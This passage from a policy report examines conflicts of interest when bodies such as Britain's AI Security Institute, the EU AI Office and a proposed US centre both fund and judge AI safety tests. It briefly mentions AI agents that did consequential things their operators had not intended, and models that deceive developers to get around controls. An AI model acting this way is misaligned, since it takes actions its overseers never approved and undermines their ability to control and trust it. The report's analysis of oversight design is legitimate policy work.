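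One case of self-review has already arisen outside grant-making. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in several organisations did consequential things that their operators had not intended. Narayan told Parliament that the AI Security Institute, like OpenAI and Anthropic, had reported such an incident of its own. By October the institute was helping to work out how Britain should respond to incidents involving AI agents, a category that includes its own. This conflict looks mild, because the institute disclosed what had happened, it shares the work with the National Cyber Security Centre, and people who have been through such an incident probably know things that others don't. It would be more serious if the institute alone decided which near misses organisations had to report.

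### How the Alignment Project chooses

The UK institute's largest known research fund is the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025. Its grants run from £50,000 to £1 million. The institute's web page *The Alignment Project* gives the amount awarded as over £27 million, while *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (AI Security Institute) gives £27 million as the total available.

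Applicants first sent in a short proposal. The institute assessed it for relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" (whether it would produce something people could use) and the team's ability to deliver. It then gave each shortlisted team a mentor from its own staff, called a "research sponsor". According to *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (AI Security Institute, 2025), the mentors could advise on a project's scope, methods, risks and budget, and checked the full proposal before the team submitted it. A separate panel then assessed the full proposal, and a selection board decided whether to fund it.

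The institute kept mentors off that panel "to avoid advocacy bias". This was a sensible separation, and it shows that the institute had thought about what happens when people judge work they have helped to shape. But the panel came late in the process. The fund received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so about 700 of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applications, or 94%, were rejected before reaching the independent panel. Research staff who would later act as mentors reviewed all of these except the ones that failed basic eligibility checks.

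Someone has to read 800 proposals, and the institute's researchers are better placed to do it than most. But their views on which methods are promising then largely decide which methods get tested at all. An independent panel that reviews proposals at the final stage cannot restore a rival technique the researchers have already rejected.

The institute is also more involved in the projects it funds than it would be if it gave a university a block grant. It told applicants to expect monthly calls with their mentors, and it generally pays each month after teams report progress. When a project ends, the fund's own team reviews the final report and decides whether the project did what it promised, according to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (AI Security Institute). If the institute later had to judge a technique from one of these projects, it would already have picked the idea,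 helped plan the work, followed it for months and decided whether the project succeeded.

The institute has published few rules on conflicts of interest. It told applicants that it would consider conflicts from the first stage onwards, but its guidance doesn't define a conflict or explain when a reviewer has to withdraw. It may well have fuller internal rules. By comparison, the American law on nuclear research contracts sets out what bidders must disclose and what the regulator can do in response.

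The fund's use of outside advisers creates a possible conflict of interest. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is one of the experts who, according to the UK AI Security Institute, "guide the direction and research focus" of the project. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, received one of the grants. The institute does not say whether advisers help select recipients, and Bengio may have had no part in the decision. The field is so small that it would lose a lot if every adviser's organisation were excluded, but the institute could settle the question by publishing which advisers stepped aside.

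The grant's licensing terms could affect later judgements. Grantees own what they invent, but the Alignment Project gets a free, worldwide licence to use it and to let others use it. This is fair to taxpayers, but it also makes a funded test cheaper for the institute to adopt than a commercial one, so budget pressure could lead the institute to favour its own projects even if nobody there felt attached to them.

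The other condition concerns publication, where the AI Security Institute told applicants that any limits would depend on the funder and the type of project, and that they should check with their mentors if they expected to publish. Some findings about how to defeat a safeguard are dangerous, so the institute would be unwise to promise that researchers can publish everything. However, the researcher most likely to need permission may be one whose results reflect badly on the technique the institute favours. A case-by-case policy does not show how often that happens or how the institute responds.

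### Developers among the backers

Outside backers of the UK institute's fund include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, along with charities, investors and the Canadian and Australian governments. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total. So companies whose models the institute tests, or may want to test, are helping to pay for its largest research programme.

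OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the existing selection process and only allowed the fund to support more projects that had already been reviewed. This is consistent with the timing, since OpenAI joined after the fund had opened. But the institute's guidance also allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria. Under that rule, a company could stay out of the process entirely or steer money towards methods that suit it. The published material doesn't show which companies, if any, did their own scoring.

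The money goes to researchers, so it isn't a payment for a favorable verdict. The larger risk is probably in the choice of which questions to fund, because a good test can delay a developer's own products.

The Alignment Project addresses conflicts of interest by having many backers, much as the Health Effects Institute relies on sponsors who disagree. But rival AI companies disagree less than those sponsors did, since they all benefit if the approved safety techniques are cheap to use.

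Some partners could also make money directly. For-profit applicants can receive venture capital, in which an investor takes a share of the company. If the institute later recommended that company's product, a partner in its fund would profit. The institute would gain nothing financially, but the partner's stake is the kind of interest that ordinary conflict-of-interest rules cover, and it would be easy to disclose.

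### Where grants meet tests

Most of the projects the institute has described have little to do with testing models. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are using the economics of incentives to study how people might control AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are trying to make the outcome of AI training more predictable. This work is close to basic science, where a funder has little stake in the results.

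LawZero is building something closer to a product, a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. If the system works, someone may ask the institute whether a developer that uses this design needs fewer other safeguards.

The overlap is greatest for research on testing itself. ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* (2025) lists benchmark design and evaluation among the Alignment Project's priorities. A smaller programme, the Challenge Fund, offers up to £200,000 per project. In *Grants* (AI Security Institute), the institute tells applicants to this fund that their research "could be applied to real world model testing" and could support its advice on policy. The institute could therefore use a grantee's test directly in its own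 work, which is a sensible aim for a funder but also creates the conflict of interest.

A similar issue arises with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Institute researchers have worked with Redwood Research, an American non-profit, to outline a safety case based on *AI control*, measures that limit the damage a model can do even if it is trying to cause harm. One of the Alignment Project's two research goals is to prevent such models from taking harmful actions, and Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, is one of the fund's advisers. If a developer submitted a safety case of this type, the institute would be judging an argument whose form its own staff helped devise.

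They might judge it very well, since people who have built such an argument know where it is likely to fail. The institute also cannot stop a release, so a mistaken verdict does less harm than one from a licensing body. The overlap would matter much more if ministers gave the institute the inspection powers in the cyber bill.

### The European AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the Commission sole power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. All providers of these models must meet documentation and copyright requirements, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of the most powerful models must also test the models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

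Under the Act, the AI Office can demand information and evaluate models itself. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, and as a last resort can restrict a model or take it off the European market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act describes the developers' duties in general terms, and a code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the detail. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with comments from nearly a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaigners. The Commission declared the code adequate after its own AI Office had chosen the experts and run the process. Individual roles overlap too, more because there are few senior experts than because of anyone's motives. Bengio, one of the chairs for the code's part on safety, also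 advises Britain's fund and founded an organisation that the fund supports.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses has to show another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, while Meta declined. Signatories commit to evaluations that match the state of the art, and in many cases to using outside evaluators, but the code does not prescribe a particular deception test. This is close to a performance-based standard and has the same weakness, which is that the AI Office has to decide which tests count as state of the art.

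The AI Office also pays for tests. In 2025 it sought contractors for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including new ways to evaluate models. The work covers risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Suppose one contractor produces a test for loss of control, and a developer presents a different test that its model passes. The AI Office would have to choose between a method it had paid for and one it had not, and the outcome could lead to a fine. No other body in the table currently faces that choice.

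The danger may be smaller here than for the imaginary institute. The AI Office buys tests mainly to check developers' claims, which is closer to confirmatory research than to funding an invention. A fined company can also challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Like other challenges by developers, this will tend to correct false alarms but not missed cases.

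The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, partly addresses the problem of missed cases because it can formally warn the AI Office that a model poses a serious risk without waiting for a developer to complain. However, the panel also helps to develop methods for evaluating models, and the Commission can appoint its members to carry out evaluations, so some of them may use or defend tests they helped to design. The Act requires members to be independent of AI providers but doesn't address their independence from the Commission's research budget.

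The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write formal technical standards in a joint committee, at the Commission's request, with many members from industry. A company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to comply with the rules that standard covers. The committee's AI work has mainly concerned high-risk uses, such as in hiring or medical devices, so most of the technical detail for general-purpose models comes from the code of practice. Once there are standards for those models, the AI Office should do less reviewing of its own work, because a separate body will have written the technical detail. But the companies on the committee will also have more influence over how regulators test their products.

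### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum publishes reports on practices such as testing models for dangerous abilities and deciding when a risk is too high. It doesn't judge whether its members follow these practices.

The Forum also has an AI Safety Fund, which its founders and several philanthropists started with more than $10 million for independent research, including work on evaluating models. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund until the Forum took over in 2025. This removed an intermediary between the companies and the researchers they support.

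The Forum's conflict is more familiar than the UK institute's. Its members sell the products that the research examines, so the studies of sponsorship bias that Bero and Grundy rely on apply to it fairly directly. The risk would be greatest if the Forum paid for an evaluation and recommended it as good practice, and regulators then copied the recommendation because it was the only detailed one available. The Forum would then have influenced a binding standard without any power of its own. But companies know a great deal about testing their own models, and regulators would be worse off without that knowledge.

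### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) proposes an American body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for US stockbrokers, inspects them and punishes those who break the rules. Brokers pay for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

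The AI version would get most of its money from industry, because Hassabis thinks it would need a lot of computing power and top technical staff. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. It would decide which models are powerful enough to count as "frontier" and would write and run the tests, working with federal agencies and national laboratories where national security is involved. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could release it in the United States.

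Hassabis wants the body to consult developers about its early tests, then develop the ability to write its own secret tests. This would make it less dependent on developers but give it a greater stake in its own methods. As sponsor, standard-setter and assessor of its own tests, it would have much the same self-review problem as a public institute, and it would also receive industry funding.

The proposal also shows how a technique can get into a standard early. Hassabis suggests that the tests could look for signs of deception, although Smith and colleagues at his company doubt that anyone can yet validate such tests. He also wants them to check for good practices such as digital watermarks on AI-generated images. Google DeepMind makes a watermarking system, SynthID, and other companies have their own. Watermarks may well be a good idea, but a body that depends on such companies for money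 and expertise would need to be able to tell whether a technique is good or merely convenient, which NIST could not do in 2006.

With a shared body, developers could not shop around for a lenient assessor, as they could with independent verification organisations. But they could still jointly press for a smaller budget or easier tests, and whether that worked would depend on the federal supervisor. Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan of this type, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The SEC would oversee the new body, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). The SEC has long experience of supervising such organisations, but its expertise is in financial markets, so it might struggle to notice a bad test for deception.

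Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers a federal agency that could block a release from the start. That would remove the industry funding, but the agency would still be reviewing its own work if it also paid for the tests.

### What would reveal favouritism

It is not known whether any AI institute has favoured a technique because it paid for the technique's development. The UK institute's published accounts of its grants do not document a case, but such accounts would be unlikely to include one. There has also been little time for a case to arise. The institute planned to tell successful applicants in November 2025 and recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, so many of the techniques are probably unfinished. The European power to impose fines was only four months old in December 2026.

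Counting decisions alone would take a long time to show whether an institute favours techniques it has funded. Suppose it behaved like the sponsor in the model of early adoption when it had paid for a technique, and like the neutral body when it hadn't. If half of all techniques worked, it would adopt 50% of those it had funded and 29% of the rest. A researcher would need about 84 funded techniques and 84 others to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance threshold. The Alignment Project's first round funded about 60 projects, many of which will never produce anything a standard could use. Even a clear gap might only mean that the institute was good at choosing what to fund.

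Later failures would be more informative, provided someone noticed them. In the same model, 30% of the funded techniques that the institute adopts turn out to be worthless, compared with about 16% of the other techniques it adopts. If the institute were good at choosing projects to fund, the funded techniques should fail less often, so a higher failure rate would suggest that it had accepted them on weaker evidence.

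Until there are enough cases to count, the best evidence would be a detailed record of each decision. For a test the institute funded and later used, the record would show who chose and shaped the project, every trial, including the unsuccessful ones, and which rival methods the institute considered. It would also show how staff handled borderline results, such as the villain's six answers in the imaginary case, and whether they decided this before or after seeing whether the model passed. An outside team could then repeat the judgement without knowing which test the institute had paid for. The institute could publish most of this record without revealing the test questions.

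## The American proposal to join research, standards and licensing in one centre

In June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would give research, standards and licensing to a single federal centre. Seven weeks later Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, with Trahan among its backers, that would give licensing to a different official. The two texts share many of their rules for developers and auditors, so comparing them helps show what difference it makes who does the licensing.

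### The centre today

The centre already exists. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The name changed again because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The centre is part of NIST, the agency that runs the encryption contests. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017, revised September 2026) lists research, testing, guidelines and standards as parts of the agency's AI work.

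The centre cannot compel developers to follow its guidance or give it access to their models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, and to work with it on research into how to test for risks and reduce them. In September 2025 it also published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security.

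CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. In April the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's head, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

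The White House has also been taking more control. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials will move there and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could be softened to suit technology companies, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money and influence. The June draft would not settle this, because it lets the commerce secretary appoint the director and gives the director no fixed term or protection against dismissal.

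### What section 102 would give it

Section 102 of the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines the centre and lists its 27 duties. Many of these concern side issues such as supply chains, job training and international meetings. The table shows the provisions that matter most for conflicts of interest.

| Provision in section 102 | What the centre would do | Role |
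|---|---|---|
| Purposes (A) and (B) | Keep the US ahead in AI research and speed up secure innovation and adoption | Promotional mandate |
| Duties (A) and (E) | Develop guidelines, best practices and voluntary standards | Standard-setter |
| Duty (B) | Evaluate American and foreign AI systems | Tester, without power to approve or block |
| Duties (H), (I) and (K) | Build security tools, defences and ways to detect AI-generated content | Developer of safety techniques |
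| Duty (L) | Develop ways to test AI systems, and check how well such tests work | Developer and reviewer of tests |
| Duty (X) | License IVOs, set their standards of practice, review their reports and discipline them | Standard-setter, and judge of the assessors |
| Duty (Y) | Study the capabilities, risks and assessment of advanced AI | Researcher |

The centre's purposes create what the National Academies committee called a conflict of obligation. The centre would have to measure national security risks from AI and also speed up AI adoption, and the draft doesn't say which comes first. The word "secure" before "innovation" softens this a little. Still, Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly to end a similar combination of duties, and it would create another by passing this draft.

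Two of the duties each include self-review in a single clause. Under (L), the centre would develop methods for testing AI systems and also test how well existing methods work, which would soon include its own. Under (K), it would develop tools for detecting AI-generated content and also evaluate other people's software that does the same job.

The draft also requires the director to consult the intelligence agencies when developing evaluation methods. The agencies have knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that the centre needs. A centre with research staff would be better able to check their advice than NIST was to check the NSA's random number generator.

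Under another clause, no government body may use information that a company shares voluntarily to regulate that company. This should encourage companies to share, but if the centre learned of a dangerous flaw through joint research, it would need to obtain the same evidence independently before anyone could act on it. Read literally, the ban might also cover audit reports, since receiving them is one of the centre's listed duties, though the sponsors are very unlikely to have intended that.

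### Doing research and paying for research

Duty (Y) in the draft requires the centre to conduct research, and other provisions let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, but section 102 gives it no power to award grants. Federal agencies can generally buy the research they need by contract, so the omission does not bar the centre from paying for outside work. It does suggest that the sponsors intended a laboratory rather than a fund like Britain's Alignment Project.

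Other parts of the draft provide for grants and prizes. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes prizes from the White House science office for work on topics including interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs. NIST would run a prize competition and could award grants for ways to measure how far AI can automate jobs, which has little to do with safety. A university team could therefore build a deception probe with prize money from the White House science office, and the centre would have no grant to defend when it judged the probe.

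This arrangement only partly fits the argument that an assessor should do research itself and leave inventions to other funders, because the draft also tells the centre to build tools. If its own staff invent the probe, the centre would be reviewing its own work more directly than the imaginary institute, which only paid for one.

The companies could fund the centre's work. The draft authorises $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, but an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress decides the actual amount separately. The centre could also charge fees to IVOs and to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These fees could cover everything the centre does under the section, including research, and the centre could spend them without further approval from Congress. If Congress went on providing $10 million and the centre's work cost $100 million, fees could in principle supply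 the other $90 million. Developers would have less leverage than voluntary donors, because the centre would set the fees by regulation and companies could not withhold them. But developers could still lobby for low fees, which would limit the research programme.

### From the laboratory to the licence

Suppose the centre's researchers build the deception probe themselves, conclude from trials on several models that it works, and publish it as a voluntary standard. Section 111 of the draft requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to explain in them how they incorporate national standards. A developer that ignored the probe would have to justify this in public, so the standard would not be entirely voluntary.

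After consulting the centre's director, the commerce secretary could also issue regulations on the methods developers use to assess catastrophic risk. A regulation that named the probe would make its use compulsory.

The centre could also favour its own probe less openly, through the licensing of auditors. Large developers would have to hire a licensed IVO to check them every six months. An organisation applying for a licence would propose its own tests, so it could suggest an alternative to the probe. But the director could grant the licence only after finding every element of the proposal adequate. An applicant that preferred to cross-examine the model would have to persuade the people who built the probe that it didn't need one.

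The director would have a great deal of discretion in making that decision. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in certain ways that include a model escaping control. A developer has done enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh this risk. For example, a model with benefits worth $40 billion is acceptable if the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is below 4%. Nobody can tell from a probe that flags 2% of the model's answers whether that chance is 1% or 10%, so someone has to interpret the score, and the probe's inventors would have strong views about what it means.

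The rules on lawsuits also push IVOs towards the centre's methods. If a model that an IVO had checked caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. An IVO that had met its legal duties and followed the centre's regulations, guidelines and recommendations could not legally be found to have committed wilful misconduct. The extra protection is modest, because wilful misconduct is hard to prove anyway. But a cautious IVO would see no legal advantage in departing from a recommendation, even one issued without public consultation.

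Timing might matter as much as the legal incentives. Developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the law's passage. The government would have 60 days to set up the centre and another three months to appoint a director, which could leave about seven months to write the rules and license the first IVOs. With so little time, it would be very convenient for the centre to use a probe it had already built. In the model of early adoption, this is the situation in which the sponsor causes harm by stopping after one good trial.

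### Who could object, and what would limit the centre

The centre could not fine or sue a developer. It would refer cases to the Attorney General, who could seek up to $1 million for each day of a violation, and state attorneys general could also sue. A poor score on the probe would not by itself be a violation. The auditing penalties cover failures such as not hiring an IVO, refusing it access or misrepresenting its findings, while a developer that receives a bad assessment has to report how it plans to respond. A developer could be punished for breaking its own risk plan, so the probe would matter more if the developer committed to using it in that plan.

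The IVO would normally assess the developer, and the centre would assess the IVO. That separation is not fully secure, because the director would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the risks from models it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled. To decide that, the centre would have to judge the models itself, perhaps through its own investigation.

An applicant denied a licence or a developer that objected to a regulation could probably sue under general administrative law. But courts would mostly review the government's procedure and reasons, as they did with EPA's ban on grantees, and not whether the probe worked. The draft provides for panels of outside experts to advise on licences, but it leaves it to the director to form them and does not make their advice binding.

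Outside researchers would have little information about the audits, because the draft exempts audit reports from freedom of information requests. The centre would publish summaries of findings across all audits, redacted as the director thought necessary to protect trade secrets, national security and public safety. If the probe and a rival test often disagreed about the same model, the public might not find out.

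Some provisions would help with missed cases. If an IVO learned that an earlier favourable finding about a model no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the centre. Employees who reported violations of federal AI law would be protected from dismissal. However, an engineer who discovers that a model passes the probe for the wrong reason has not necessarily discovered a violation, and the IVO that must report would depend on the developer for its fee.

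Most of these powers would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, so Congress could let them lapse if the centre performed badly. But each developer would go through only about four or five rounds of audits in that time, too few to show whether the centre had favoured its own methods.

### Conflict rules for the auditors but not the centre

The draft requires the director to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs. IVOs would have to disclose who funds them and show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the lead auditor would sign a statement that the IVO had no conflicts. The draft has no matching rule for the centre, which could invent a test, recommend it, license the IVOs that use it and reject those that do not, without explaining how it had kept these decisions separate.

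Other rules fill a little of the gap. Federal employees generally may not take part in decisions that affect their own finances, so an official who owned shares in an AI company would have to stand aside. The draft would require outside fellows and contractors doing AI work for an agency to certify that they will not perform work reserved for government officials. That should keep a developer's employee on secondment from deciding who gets a licence. Neither rule covers an official who owns no shares but spent two years building the probe.

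The rules for IVOs require independence "from the artificial intelligence industry" but not from the centre. Suppose the researchers who built the probe leave the centre and found an IVO that takes no money from developers. It would easily pass the main test, and their former colleagues would then decide whether its method was adequate. The director could write a rule against this, but the draft does not require one.

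The centre would send Congress a yearly report on its budget, goals and staffing, as well as competition with other countries and new AI capabilities. It would not have to report how well its own tests had performed or how often it had turned down rival methods. Adding those two items would take very little extra work.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte introduced the narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the June draft. It does not mention the centre. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for developers' risk plans, license IVOs and decide whether their methods were adequate.

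| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria? | The centre and the commerce secretary | The new under secretary |
| Who licenses the IVOs? | The centre | The new under secretary |
| Who hires the IVO? | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays for the methods? | The centre for its own tools, IVOs for theirs | Mainly IVOs, since the bill provides no research money |

The bill removes much of the self-review, because an under secretary with no laboratory has no probe to defend. But without a laboratory, the under secretary might also be unable to tell a good test from a bad one. The obvious solution would be to ask the centre for help, but the centre is in the same department and both would answer to the commerce secretary. The separation is therefore internal at most, and the bill contains no rules about contact between them.

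Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need an independent verification organisation (IVO). Somewhat smaller developers would instead need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own plans, and they could not make the auditor's pay depend on the result.

The bill is also more open than the draft. An IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, which would give the developer less chance to press for changes before officials see it. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a redacted version. The GAO would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry, but not on whether the government favoured its own methods.

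The stakes would be higher because the commerce secretary could order a developer to stop developing or releasing a model, or even using it internally, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days, and a final order 90 days at a time. If the secretary had published methods for judging such a risk, officials would have to apply them and include the result in the written reasons for a final order.

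This last rule makes it harder for officials to pick a convenient test after seeing what the model does. But it also gives the department's own methods a formal place in its most powerful decision. Suppose the secretary had published the centre's deception probe. A developer that thought the probe had raised a false alarm could ask for a hearing, and the government would have to show that it had enough evidence. The secretary, or someone the secretary chose, would run the hearing, so Commerce would have built the test, applied it and heard the first appeal. The developer could later go to a federal court, which could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

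The bill requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception substantially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Someone would have to decide from the start which behaviour counts as deception, with all the difficulties that Smith and colleagues described.

### What the states would keep

States have tried arrangements that involve government less in verification methods. California's failed SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the Attorney General designate private verifiers based on the plans they submitted. Developers could then have chosen to seek certification. As in Connecticut's pilot scheme, the incentive would have been legal protection and the verifiers would have used their own methods, so the state would have had no method of its own to defend. The state would still have needed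 enough expertise to recognise a bad plan.

Either federal proposal would restrict what states can do. The June draft would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws about how people use them. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: disclosing catastrophic risks, undergoing outside audits and reporting incidents. A voluntary scheme like Connecticut's would probably survive because it imposes no duty, but a state could not require its own audits with different tests.

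Developers reasonably complain about facing many different audits. But if the federal criteria rated the probe too highly, a state that required another test might be the first to discover the error, and federal law would leave such testing to volunteers.

### The arguments and the state of the bills

Supporters of the June draft want to take the judgement of risk away from developers. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that published safety plans leave companies "grading their own homework", and welcomes the proposal to let the centre decide what level of risk is acceptable. This is a good answer to the developers' conflict of interest, but it does not address the centre's own conflict. The centre would build tests and then judge proposals to replace them, so it would partly be judging its own work.

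Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes independent verification, praised the FRONTIER Act for creating a competitive market of verifiers. Competition could protect rival methods if several IVOs won licences with different tests. It could also lead developers to look for the most lenient IVO, as AI Frontiers warned. Neither text stops a developer from choosing its own IVO. Obernolte defends the bill by arguing that it concentrates on the largest developers and most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

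Industry critics of the June draft mostly objected to how burdensome it would be. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its requirements to share data. Critics worried about cost might prefer one official test to several competing ones, so this objection could strengthen the centre's position.

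The June draft never advanced as a whole, and its parts have proceeded separately. On 25 June the House science committee unanimously approved another Obernolte bill, which would write the centre into law under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. That bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, a fifth of the draft's figure. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need.

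The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on 23 July, the last action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress passed both bills, the centre would be responsible for research and voluntary standards, and the under secretary would be responsible for licences. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

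## Designs that separate or combine the roles

Whoever reintroduces the American bills in 2027 will again have to decide who pays for tests, who writes them into rules and who issues licences. Governments have options besides giving all three roles to one centre or leaving licensing to an official with no laboratory. The argument that combined roles bias judgement depends on four conditions: the body has a stake in the technique, it has discretion, its critics depend on its money while rival techniques go unfunded, and nobody outside corrects its mistakes. Each of the seven designs in the table weakens at least one of these conditions, and a government could use several together.

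| Design | What it weakens | Knowledge it loses | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | The stake | What assessors learn from experiments, unless they keep a laboratory | Several bodies hiring from one small pool | One minister controls every budget, or nobody acts on the research |
| Internal separation | The stake, in part | Little, unless staff stop talking to each other | Low | The shared head overrides it |
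| Grants chosen by a council or separate fund | The stake and the single research agenda | What staff learn from choosing projects | Research that does not answer the assessor's questions | The same few experts sit on both sides |
| Performance-based standard | Discretion in the standard | None directly | Expensive proof of results | The assessor's favourite test becomes the unofficial measure |
| Paid fault-finding | Dependence of critics, lack of correction | None | Fees and access to models | The body explains the faults away |
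| Fixed review dates and failure criteria | Discretion, lack of correction | None | Repeated trials and some wrongful suspensions | The sponsor writes lenient criteria |
| Recusal and disclosure | Individual stakes | The advice of whoever steps aside | Low in a large field, high in a small one | Disclosure changes nothing or makes advice worse |

### Separate bodies

Product certification is a working example of structural separation. A manufacturer may need a laboratory or certifier to check that its product meets the rules, and an *accreditation body* checks whether that laboratory or certifier is competent. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008*, each country's accreditation body may not sell advice to laboratories and certifiers, own shares in them or offer any service they provide. The people who assess a laboratory may not also decide whether to accredit it. Accreditors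 from other countries regularly evaluate each national body, and their European association publishes the results.

The international standard for accreditation bodies, ISO/IEC 17011, contains a similar ban. Its 2017 edition, *Conformity assessment*, defines impartiality a little more loosely, as either having no conflicts of interest or resolving them so that they do not harm the accreditor's later work. The EU leaves accreditors less choice. Some governments had been asking accreditors to carry out other kinds of assessment, and the European Commission's *Activities of Accreditation bodies that are not accreditation* (2014) said this had to stop. It explained that the regulation exists to rule out potential conflicts, so an accreditor may not decide for itself whether extra assessment work creates one.

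Rules like these would stop the centre in the June draft from both evaluating AI models and licensing the IVOs that do so.

European rules also stop certifiers from developing what they certify. European Accreditation's *Consultancy, and the Independence of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2020) classes outsourced research and development for a manufacturer as "more than consultancy" and says that international standards forbid it. European Accreditation's *Question 41.1 Impartiality, Cl. 5.2.5 of ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* says that a related ban on consultancy by certifiers of management systems covers any part of government that does the certifying.

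These rules would not clearly cover the imaginary institute, because it paid a university and not a manufacturer. The regulation also allows the EU, which makes the rules, to fund research and laboratory work that supports product assessment. Accreditation does much less to separate sponsors from standard-setting than to separate assessors from the services they assess.

Separation is inconvenient even in fields with plenty of experts. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Considerations for Procurement of Consultancy Services and Conformity Assessment Services* warns that if a tender asks one supplier for both advice and certification, accredited certifiers cannot bid. In AI, the three bodies would also have to compete for the same few experts. Legal separation may not bring much independence either. OPRR and NIOSH each had a different head from the body they needed to be independent of,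 but their own department still cut their staff. A budget voted directly by the legislature and a fixed term for the head would protect an assessor better than legal separation alone.

### Separate offices

Internal separation is cheaper and lets assessors keep consulting researchers. The institute could have one director for grants and another for assessments, with separate budgets and no say over each other's staff. Assessors could ask researchers how a probe behaves, but they would record any discussion of a pending case in the case file, and researchers would not see a draft verdict. Staff on both sides could still discuss the science freely. This arrangement would keep most of the exchange of information that Carrigan and Poole feared losing.

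The weak point is the person in charge of both directors, who announced the grant, has to show the minister results and can move money between the offices. For the same reason, it makes sense that the GAO refuses to treat an audit organisation's offices as independent of each other. Unless a law protects it, as French law partly protects the experts in the merged nuclear authority, internal separation also lasts only as long as the leadership wants it. Internal separation can stop the researcher who built the probe from influencing a verdict on a particular model, but it is much less useful when the whole institute's reputation depends on the probe staying in the standard.

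### Moving the grants elsewhere

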